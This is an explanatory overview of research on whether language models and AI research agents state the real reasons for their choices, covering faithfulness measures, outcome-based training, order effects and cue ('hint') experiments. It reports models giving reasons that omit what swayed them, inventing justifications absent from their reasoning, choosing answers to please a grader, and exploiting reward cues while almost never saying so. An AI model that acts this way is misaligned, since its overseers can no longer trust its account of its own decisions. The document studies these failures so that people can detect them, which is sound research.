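# Whether AI research agents give their real reasons for choosing a research direction

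## What does it mean for a stated reason to be the real one?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research with little human direction. Part of its work is choosing a research direction, which is a question or line of work to pursue ahead of the alternatives before anyone knows how it will turn out. The ability to judge which directions are worth pursuing is called research taste, and researchers have begun to train language models for it. The same models can write a rationale, which is a written reason for the choice. Researchers call a rationale faithful when it reports the factors that determined the choice. An unfaithful rationale can still read well, which is a problem for anyone who supervises research agents and has little other evidence of why they chose a direction.

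*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) presents eight language models with choices of this kind. In its sample question, a project trains agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers. The prompt lists the results so far, including the trained agent's scores of 57.2% on questions that kept the papers' own wording and 44.9% on paraphrased ones. The model must pick the next step. Option A gives the agents tools that scientists use for tasks such as following citations from paper to paper and checking how reliable a source is. Option B adds points at which human experts approve, revise or redirect the agents' decisions.

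Suppose, as an invented example, that a research agent picks the citation tools and writes, "They will give a measurable result sooner." Trehan and Chopra scored only which option each model picked, not whether its reasoning was sound. The evidence on whether such reasons are real comes almost entirely from other tasks, such as comparing job applicants or answering medical questions, so applying it to research directions is an inference.

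### Plausible, sound, faithful

The agent's sentence is plausible if it convinces the reader. It is sound if its premises are true and support choosing the citation tools. It is faithful if the agent would have chosen differently without the prospect of an early result.

A stated reason can be plausible without being sound or faithful. Suppose an agent picked the tools only because they came first in the prompt. (Every model that Trehan and Chopra tested changed its pick on some pairs when they swapped the options.) Suppose also that nobody has collected the citation data yet, so the tools would take a year to evaluate. The sentence about an early result is then neither sound nor faithful, but it is plausible and may still convince a busy supervisor.

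Now suppose the citation data exists and the agent writes that exact-match scoring carries over to citation traversal without new annotation. In this version, the claim is true, and it is a good argument for the tools, because the project would have to recruit experts before it could measure anything about option B. The rationale is sound, but it does not persuade the supervisor, who does not follow the jargon, and it is not the agent's real reason, because the order of the options still decided the choice.

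An agent that chose its tools because they came first in the list, and said so, would be giving a faithful rationale but a bad argument for the choice.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers must distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect how a model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Earlier authors had drawn this distinction, but much of the field blurred it. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also pointed out that people cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure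 plausibility, even when the raters are careful.

Plausibility also varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson even though a doctor may see that the reasoning is flawed. They add that a model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer, so the error does not show that the explanation was unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for user-friendly explanations pushes developers towards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

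Philosophers drew the line between sound and faithful reasons much earlier, for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which favours introducing it, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cited child obesity in her speech, her stated reason would be sound but unfaithful. The entry also allows for reasons that explain an act without favouring it or motivating anyone. An option's position in a list looks like this kind of reason. One can therefore ask what a language model's choice depended on without first settling whether the model has motives.

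The philosopher Donald Davidson held that explaining an act by its reasons is a form of causal explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that we have many reasons for acting as we did, but only one is the reason we acted, and only causation can account for the difference. The research agent's choice is similar, except that several factors may together cause it. Citation tools, for example, might produce an early result and also suit the way scientists work. An accurate list of these advantages does not show which of them caused the choice, or whether any did.

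### Two definitions of faithfulness

Most experiments make the causal idea precise with an intervention. The experimenter changes one factor in the prompt, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the choice changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states the resulting rule that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor influenced the decision. This rule gives four cases for the agent's sentence.

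| | The agent cites an early result | The agent does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The prospect of an early result changed the choice | Faithful | Unfaithful: leaves out a real factor |
| It did not change the choice | Unfaithful: cites an idle factor | Faithful |

Without the bottom row, a model could cheat by repeating its whole prompt as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that such a model would never leave out an influential factor. Something close to this happened in their experiments with Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and checked whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. On a set of common-sense questions, the largest model left out only 24.1% of the words that had changed its answer, its best result on any of three datasets. But it mentioned words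 that had not changed its answer almost as often. The correlation between how much a word influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was 0.083, compared with 0.411 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

A language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) defines a factor's influence by how much changing it shifts the probabilities of the model's answers. The paper measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution of answers to the original question and its distribution after one factor is changed. The factor's causal effect is the average divergence over all the other values the factor could take. The paper then computes how often the model's explanations, for the original and altered questions, imply that the factor mattered. Faithfulness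 on a question is the correlation between these two quantities across all the factors in it. Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for a graded score of this kind because they expected any explanation to lose some information about the model's actual process, which would make every method fail a yes-or-no standard.

One example from Matton and colleagues shows why the definition needs an intervention. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials it preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age. They then swapped only the genders. If skills and age had driven the choice, the model would still have preferred the 26-year-old, now a man. It preferred the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time, and a sample explanation now cited her age and experience as advantages.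 None of the explanations mentioned gender, and each looks reasonable when read alone.

For the research agent, the matching intervention would be to change the project's details so that the citation tools take longer to evaluate than the expert approval. If the agent still picks the tools, the prospect of an early result didn't affect its choice. Research options may be hard to edit this way, though. Matton and colleagues assume that each factor can change without affecting the others, but a slower project usually costs more too. The rule also fails when two factors are each enough to produce the choice. Removing either one changes nothing, so under the rule both are wrongly classed as having no effect.

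The predictive definition, used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. An observer sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. The paper scales the improvement to get its measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG). In one failure it reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responded to a moral dilemma in which a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders reversed, it chose to swerve, though a reader relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

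An earlier form of this idea appears in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), in which people read a model's explanation and then guessed how the model would answer altered questions. The accuracy of their guesses did not correlate with how plausible the explanation was.

The causal and predictive definitions will often agree about a rationale, but not always. If an agent says it chose a direction for its early results, the real cause may be that it prefers technical work to work that involves people. Because technical options also tend to give measurable results sooner, a supervisor who believes the stated reason will still predict most of the agent's choices. The reason passes the predictive test but fails the causal one, and the supervisor will discover the mistake only when the agent chooses between a slow technical option and a quick one that involves people. Mayne and colleagues found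 something related: explanations from a different model that had given the same answer also helped observers, though less than the model's own explanations did. A reason can also pass the causal test but fail the predictive one. The prospect of an early result may decide one choice because the options are otherwise equal, then have no effect on the next ten. The causal definition seems better suited to auditing a single decision, and the predictive one to deciding whether to delegate many.

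### How a model writes a choice and a reason

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the system selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This process produces both the letter A that records the agent's choice and the sentence about early results. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that an explanation is unlikely to reflect real introspection, because the model generates it in the same way as the answer and without access to information about how the answer arose. That may be too strong, since Mayne and colleagues found some signs of self-knowledge, but nothing in the process guarantees that the stated reason matches the cause of the choice.

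A model can state its reason before or after it makes a choice. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which follow the answer, from chain-of-thought explanations, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends only on the text before it, so a post-hoc explanation cannot have caused the choice, although it may still correctly report what did. A chain of thought can shape the answer, but sometimes it does not. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut models' reasoning short at successive points and made them answer early. On some tasks the answer barely changed, which suggests that the model had in effect settled on it before the reasoning began.

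Siegel and colleagues use the term "causal faithfulness" when they also require the answer to depend on the reasoning text. Reasoning can meet this requirement and still break the rule about mentioning influential factors. For example, an agent's choice might depend heavily on a chain of thought about early results that the model would never have written if the options had been listed in the other order.

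Outcome training is another reason for doubt. Developers have a model write out its reasoning and an answer, score only the answer, and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the version that Yu and colleagues study, a program checks the answer. The reward is the same whether or not the written reasoning produced the answer. An agent trained this way on research directions would receive its reward when the citation tools turned out well, regardless of what it had written about early results. Its rationales might still be faithful, but the reward doesn't directly encourage that.

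### Unfaithfulness without lying

A rationale can be unfaithful without being a lie. Lying is usually understood as saying something one believes to be false, with the intent to mislead. A rationale is unfaithful if it merely fails to match the factors that drove the choice. If an agent picks an option because it was listed first but cites early results, it may have no record that the order influenced it, and so have nothing to conceal.

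Mayne and colleagues have some evidence for this innocent reading. They examined which details of a question were associated with badly misleading explanations. On a task about predicting people's incomes, education and occupation stood out. Sex, race and age had no noticeable effect, although sex and race should have stood out if models were covering up social bias. The researchers attribute most of the unfaithfulness they saw to trouble articulating how the model uses the relevant facts. However, their tasks gave the models no clear incentive to misreport, and the researchers leave open what happens when a model has one.

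### Answering an idle reason

A supervisor who only wants to know whether the citation tools are a good idea can largely ignore faithfulness. She can check whether the citation data exist and how long the tests would take, and the answers will matter to the decision whatever caused the agent's choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate critically.

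Steering the agent is different because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Suppose the supervisor prefers option B, expert approval, but the agent picks the tools and says they will give a measurable result sooner. She finds experts who can start on Monday, so that option B will produce figures just as fast. This should change the agent's choice if its stated reason was faithful. But if the order of the options decided the choice, and that order stays the same, the agent picks the tools again and perhaps gives a new reason, much as GPT-3.5 found new merits in whichever candidate was the woman.

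## How do AI systems learn to choose research directions, and where do their written reasons come from?

Researchers have trained language models to judge research directions. The training data records how many citations a paper received, which journal published it, or how well an idea worked when a program tested it. The training evaluates the model's choice or the result, but doesn't check whether a stated reason was the real one, and some of it involves no stated reasons.

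### What the training rewards

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to compare papers. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. The papers in each pair come from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model called Scientific Judge reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper will be cited more.

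During training the model answers each question several times. An answer earns 1 if it matches the citation record and 0 if it doesn't. The training method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that output again, including the reasoning. Suppose six of a model's eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. All six right answers are reinforced equally, even if the reasoning for one was based on the importance of the topic and the reasoning for another on the popularity of the method. Another term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model. This keeps the reasoning close to what the reference model would have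 written, but it doesn't compare the reasoning with the choice.

Training raised the accuracy of a judge built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7% on test pairs, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. The judge scored 83.1% on papers published after its training data ended. In one example, it compared a paper on an optimisation algorithm with a paper on generating training data and correctly picked the algorithm paper. Its written reason was that such algorithms stay useful while methods of producing data change quickly.

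That may well have been the reason, but the judge would have received the same reward for the same paragraph if it had responded instead to a style of abstract typical of famous laboratories. This is a serious possibility when citations are the signal, because earlier research cited by Trehan and Chopra suggests that they reflect how visible the authors are and how prestigious the venue is more than the quality of the work. The judge sees no author names, though an abstract could hint at who wrote it.

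Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper, reasons about it and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. The judge compares every proposal in a group with every other, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. With eight proposals there are 28 comparisons, and a proposal that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 0.71. This reward does depend on what the model writes, since the abstract contains the case for the idea. However, the judge is a citation predictor, and it compares the proposals before anyone has run the studies. An abstract that overstated what the idea could achieve might win too. If so, this kind of training would make the written case more plausible without making it more faithful.

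Journal decisions can also serve as a signal more simply. Trehan and Chopra cite work that fine-tunes models on institutional traces, the record of what a field published and where. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model an input with the desired output and adjust it to make that output more likely. If the desired output is only the journal's tier, the model learns to produce a label and writes no rationale. A supervisor who wants a rationale has to ask for it separately, and the training does nothing to make that rationale reflect whatever produced the label.

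Experiments give a more direct signal. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposes ways to improve language model training, and an automated executor turns each proposal into code and runs it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the reward for what appear to be the same experiments. For ideas about further training of an existing model, the reward is the resulting accuracy. For ideas about training a model from scratch, it is one divided by the model's error, so a lower error gives a higher reward. If an idea's code fails to run, the reward is zero.

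This reward improved the average result but not the best one, because the model converged on simple ideas. A choice can therefore have a cause that the model's rationale is unlikely to include. If failed runs earn nothing, the model may learn to favour simple ideas because they ran reliably during training. When a supervisor asks why it chose one of them, it might write that the idea needs little compute to test. That could be true, and even a good argument, without being the reason training led the model to favour such ideas.

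*How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) trains a small model to write scripts that speed up code for graphics processors. The model earns partial credit when a script gets through early stages, such as compiling, and a bonus only if the resulting code gives correct results and runs measurably faster. The paper deliberately leaves the model's explanatory text out of the reward, so the model can't earn anything by claiming a speed-up it hasn't achieved. This seems a sensible protection against persuasive but false claims.

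### Four places where a rationale can arise

A supervisor who reads a reason for choosing the citation tools needs to know at what point the model wrote it.

The model may write its reasons before it chooses. Scientific Judge does this, and so do the models in Trehan and Chopra's test, which are prompted to write a step-by-step thought process followed by a single letter. The reasons could therefore have caused the choice, although Yu and colleagues found that such reasoning sometimes makes little difference.

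An explanation can also be post hoc even when it comes before the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. They prompted the models to write a paragraph of 80 to 120 words and then give a probability. But many current models first reason in a separate stretch of text, which can run to thousands of tokens at high settings. If a model settles the question there, the paragraph explains a choice it has already made.

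A model may also choose first and explain afterwards in the same output. Its choice is then already in its context when it writes the explanation. The most likely continuation of "I chose the citation tools because" is an argument for citation tools, so the supervisor learns only what case the model can make for them.

Sometimes an agent presents a research idea and the reasons for it in one output, with no sign of which came first. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, gave agents the reference papers behind 152 conference papers and asked for new ideas, each with a problem, a research gap, a motivation and a method. An AI judge found that 78.4% of the ideas mainly combined elements of the reference papers. In a sample of 20 that the researchers checked by hand, 17 of the agents' ideas fitted this pattern and none of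 the corresponding human ideas did. The finished text would look the same whether an agent noticed a gap and combined two methods to fill it, or combined the methods first and then described a gap to fit them.

In other systems, the model writes the proposal in a separate call (a fresh request) after the direction has been settled. Si and colleagues also tested a paper-writing stage, where the agent received the human authors' idea, experiment plan and findings and only had to write them up. Its papers scored 0.70 out of 1 for scientific argumentation, measured by agreement with the human originals. When agents had to find the idea themselves, even the best idea for each paper fully matched only 12% of the checklist items about the human authors' motivation. The comparison is loose, because the agent was given the motivation at the writing stage. Still, it could argue competently for a direction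 it had no part in choosing. This suggests that a well-argued proposal is weak evidence that the direction was chosen for the stated reasons.

Finally, numerical scores may determine the ranking before anyone asks for a reason. In one version of their test, Baig and colleagues show the model a single proposal and ask for a score from 1 to 5, to two decimal places. Comparing the scores afterwards gives the ranking. Suppose an agent gave the citation tools 3.62 and expert approval 3.48 this way. If its supervisor asks why it preferred the tools, the agent can write a comparison, but it didn't compare them when scoring, because it saw only one option at a time. The supervisor is asking about a gap of 0.14, which might disappear if the agent scored both again.

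The benchmark's proposals went through this kind of filter. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, drafted many proposals, and further calls to the same model graded them and kept the best. Each proposal already included an argument in its favor before grading began. That argument may have influenced the grader, but it can't be a report of why the grader kept the proposal.

### When the order of the options changes the choice

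Trehan and Chopra's study, the source of the citation-tools example, shows how general-purpose models choose directions without special training in research taste. They started with 41 machine-learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs, and kept 19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each paper's goal, results and suggestions for future work. For every suggestion, they chose an alternative of roughly equal length from the future-work suggestions of similar papers and checked that it was a plausible next step. Each model saw each of the resulting 80 pairs twice, once in each order.

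A model agreed with the authors if it picked their direction in both orders, and stably disagreed if it picked the alternative in both orders. Otherwise, its choice changed with the order. Random guessing would produce agreement 25% of the time, stable disagreement 25% of the time, and a changed choice 50% of the time.

| Model | Agreed with the authors | Stably disagreed | Flipped with the order |
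|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

Disagreement with the authors shouldn't be counted as an error, because the alternative may have been the better direction. The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. On 24 of the 80, at least four models stably preferred the alternative. Always choosing the option that most resembled the project description would have matched the authors on 80% of pairs, more than any model did, so the models weren't simply following that rule.

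People didn't always side with the authors either. In a pilot, ten participants gave 108 responses on 23 of the pairs. They declined to choose 13 times, and 58 of the remaining 95 responses (61.1%) favoured the authors' direction. Most participants' highest qualification was a bachelor's degree, and the median experience in machine learning was three years. Each participant saw a pair in only one order, so the pilot can't show whether order sways people too.

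The published excerpts of the models' reasoning show that the same facts can support different choices. One question described the project in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, whose executor ran over 90% of ideas successfully but had more trouble with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the high overall rate and concluded that execution was working well, so the project should redesign its training objective. GPT-OSS-120B cited the lower rate on complex ideas and concluded that the project should improve the executor. Both arguments are reasonable, so a supervisor who read only one would have little reason to suspect that the same results could justify the other choice.

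The flipped choices are the most direct evidence about faithfulness, although Trehan and Chopra don't draw this conclusion themselves. Both versions of a question contain the same project, results and two options. Suppose a model picks the citation tools when they come first and expert approval when that comes first. The merits of the options are the same both times, so they can't explain the switch. If the order explains it, a rationale that cites only merits omits something that changed the choice. Across all eight models, choices flipped in 121 of 640 cases, or about 19%.

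Several things weaken this inference. One is that some of the flips may be noise. Trehan and Chopra took one response per prompt, at a setting meant to make models give the same answer each time, but models don't always do so. In an earlier trial with three options per question, Trehan and Chopra asked each model every question three times. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer all three times on 91.4% of questions, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 45.7%. Some choices would therefore have changed even if the options had stayed in place.

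Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In the same trial, Qwen3 Max Thinking picked the authors' direction 25.7% of the time when it came first and 68.6% when it came last. Baig and colleagues separated the two effects more carefully by measuring how far a model's probability moved when they swapped the proposals and how far it moved when they asked again in the same order. For Qwen3.7-Max, the average shift was 25 percentage points after a swap and 16 after a repeat. For Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, both averages were 4 points. Order seems to affect some models beyond the ordinary variation between runs, and others hardly at all.

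If an agent considers two directions almost equally good, their order may only break the tie. Its rationale would then be right about the merits of the option it chose and wrong only in implying that those merits decided the choice. Trehan and Chopra's other checks suggest that some choices were close. When they reworded the prompts behind the 169 stable disagreements, most of the disagreements survived. In the rest, the choice usually began to flip with the order instead of moving to the authors' side. A supervisor would benefit from knowing about even a near-tie, because she could then choose on other grounds, such as cost.

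Trehan and Chopra scored only the final letter, so their results don't show how many rationales mentioned the order. They have published all the model responses, so someone could count, though probably few rationales mentioned it.

### What extra reasoning adds

None of this work directly tests whether an agent's rationale for a research direction is faithful. The TASTE benchmark comes closest. Its 92 pairs of proposals come from a set of 50. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed them in twos, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The models they tested scored between 41% and 60%, and most did no better than chance.

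Fable 5 had the highest score, and it improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. When it rated proposals one at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. The benchmark is small, and each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

If the gain is real, the extra reasoning improves the model's accuracy, but this isn't evidence that the stated reasons do. The prompt asks for a paragraph of the same length at every setting, so the improvement presumably comes from the longer reasoning before the paragraph. That reasoning might help because its arguments are good, or because the additional text gives the model more computation before it answers. A supervisor who reads the paragraph sees a short account of a longer process, and she can't tell from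 the accuracy score whether the account is right.

Another finding by Baig and colleagues is more encouraging. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and both the models and the human researchers were instructed not to focus on how well it did so. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify the models' justifications. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of justifications rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Baig and colleagues hid the questions, average accuracy across five models rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 same-question pairs and didn't change on the other pairs.

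The models said they were relying on the question mostly in the cases where removing it made a difference, which is the overall pattern that faithful justifications would produce. But the analysis doesn't match individual justifications to individual choices. A model could have cited the question on one pair but been influenced by it, without saying so, on another.

Baig and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. For the five models they report, judgements of importance correlated closely with the models' own preferences (0.56 to 0.83). Judgements of novelty hardly correlated with those preferences (−0.22 to 0.12), although they did predict the researchers' preferences. If one of these models gave novelty as its reason for preferring a proposal, that reason would therefore deserve some suspicion. The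 importance judgements also need careful interpretation, since a model might call a proposal important because it already favours it.

Such text is easy to take at face value. When Baig and colleagues added examples of researchers' past ratings to the prompt, they concluded from the resulting justifications that models were relying on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, so they left the examples out of the main benchmark. They may have been right, but they made a research decision by treating the models' stated reasons as real, as a supervisor of research agents would.

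### Good first ideas and rejected papers

A choice between two options is far simpler than a research project, where an agent picks a direction, tests it and often has to pick again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied this longer process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

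The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had discarded their best ideas after small, weak tests and hadn't returned to them. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing course. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed similarly. Two questions and a handful of runs can't establish how research agents perform in general, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, a supervisor would want an agent to explain decisions like dropping an idea or settling on a method early.

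They also show how the stated reason for a final direction can leave out what led to it. One agent tried to build a tool that detects when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Its early attempts failed, so it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agent was also influenced by having to produce a paper, with no option to stop without one. If that requirement helped push it towards a negative result, an introduction explaining why the result matters would leave out part of the real reason. That omission needn't be dishonest. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion, and the agents had given up more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

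Good writing may make such gaps harder to notice. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025. Experts then compared some of the proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The agents' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Kirgis and colleagues went through their own agents' logs hour by hour to find out why the agents had ended up with weak directions.

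## How often do language models leave out what swayed them?

An agent's logs record what it wrote while making a decision, but a reader can't tell what it left out without already knowing what influenced it. Researchers therefore plant the influence themselves. In a hint experiment, they add a cue to a question that suggests a particular answer, keep the cases where the model switches to that answer, and count how often it mentions the cue. The experiments in this section use questions with known answers and a few fixed options, not choices of research direction.

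### Planting a cue

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a method for testing this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and checked whether the models' chains of thought mentioned the bias. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought didn't mention it.

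Young (2026) ran a later and much wider version in *Lie to Me*. Suppose a model answers A to a question with no cue. It then sees the same question with an added sentence, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which Young chose at random from the wrong options. If the model now answers C, Young counts the answer as swayed. Young drops the case if the model gives any other answer, because it has no influence to disclose. For each swayed answer, Young then checks whether the model acknowledges the professor in its reasoning.

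mention rate = swayed cases that acknowledge the cue ÷ all swayed cases

Young asked each version of a question only once, so a few answers may have changed to C by chance. If the model didn't mention an influence in those cases, Young would have counted an omission even though there was no influence to report.

### The first tests of reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models that reason at length before answering, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six types of cue, including an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and information about how a program would grade the question. According to Young, who reused the six types, Claude acknowledged the cues that swayed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted a cue also tended to be longer than reasoning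 that mentioned one, so a long explanation isn't a reliable sign that a model has disclosed what swayed it.

Chen and colleagues also examined how training models on outcomes affects how often they mention the cues that swayed them. By Young's account, the rate rose modestly at first and then levelled off. When training taught models to exploit cues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, which is worrying for research agents trained on outcomes.

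### Twelve open models

Young's study covers 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 questions, 300 from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Written cues swayed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained one.

Young used two methods to measure whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The first searched for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged every case.

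| What the cue claimed | Swayed cases | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question mark this answer as correct | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
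| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All written cues | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. The phrase search accepted any reasoning that contained a matching phrase, while Sonnet had instructions to reject reasoning that mentioned the cue but then argued independently of it. For example, a model might note the professor's opinion, then choose C after making its own case for it. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet would not, because the model's case doesn't rely on the professor's opinion. The model had picked A before it heard from the professor, so Sonnet's standard seems closer to what a supervisor needs.

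*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) analyses the same cases and reports a third overall figure, 74.4%, from phrase matching alone. The method also changes which models look candid. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the phrase search and panel but seventh by Sonnet's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third, although Young writes that the relative rankings are stable.

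The wording of the cues probably matters as well. Sonnet judged that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of swayed cases, far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge applied a broader standard. So there is no single rate at which models leave out what swayed them. On Young's two overall figures, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the cue in a sixth to a third of swayed cases, even though his cues were hard to miss.

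### What the answer leaves out

These rates are for the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Young also searched the traces and the answers separately for keywords such as "professor", "grader" and "unauthorized". On average, 87.5% of a model's traces contained a keyword, but only 28.6% of its answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) sorted a slightly larger set of 10,506 swayed cases by where the keywords appeared. In 55.4% of cases they appeared only in the trace, in 32.4% they appeared in both the trace and the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. They appeared only in the answer in 48 cases (0.5%).

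Keywords are a crude measure. A model that writes "the person who asked seems knowledgeable" has acknowledged the professor without using a listed word. The lists also include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in a trace thousands of tokens long. Chance matches are less likely in a short answer, so the true gap between the two may be smaller than the measured one.

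The answer format also explains the zero for GPT-OSS-120B. Every model received a standing instruction to give its final answer as a single letter, and GPT-OSS-120B usually complied. Young reports that it wrote only a letter in 447 of 452 swayed cases with the grading cue, though a table in the same paper lists 422 such cases. A single letter can't mention a grader or give any other reason. DeepSeek-R1 received the same instruction but often explained its answers anyway, and 72.5% of them contained a keyword. GPT-OSS-120B gave readers almost no reasons, so the zero doesn't show that it gave false ones.

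A few answers contained false reasons. In one question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B, but the cue pointed to D. Its published answer defended D on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. Young did not find that argument anywhere in the trace. In another case, Qwen3.5-27B wrote in its answer that it had to choose D to satisfy the grading system. Young read just over 60 cases closely and found that, in the models least open about the cue, most answers that omitted it were just a letter with no explanation. He doesn't count the invented arguments, so their frequency is unknown.

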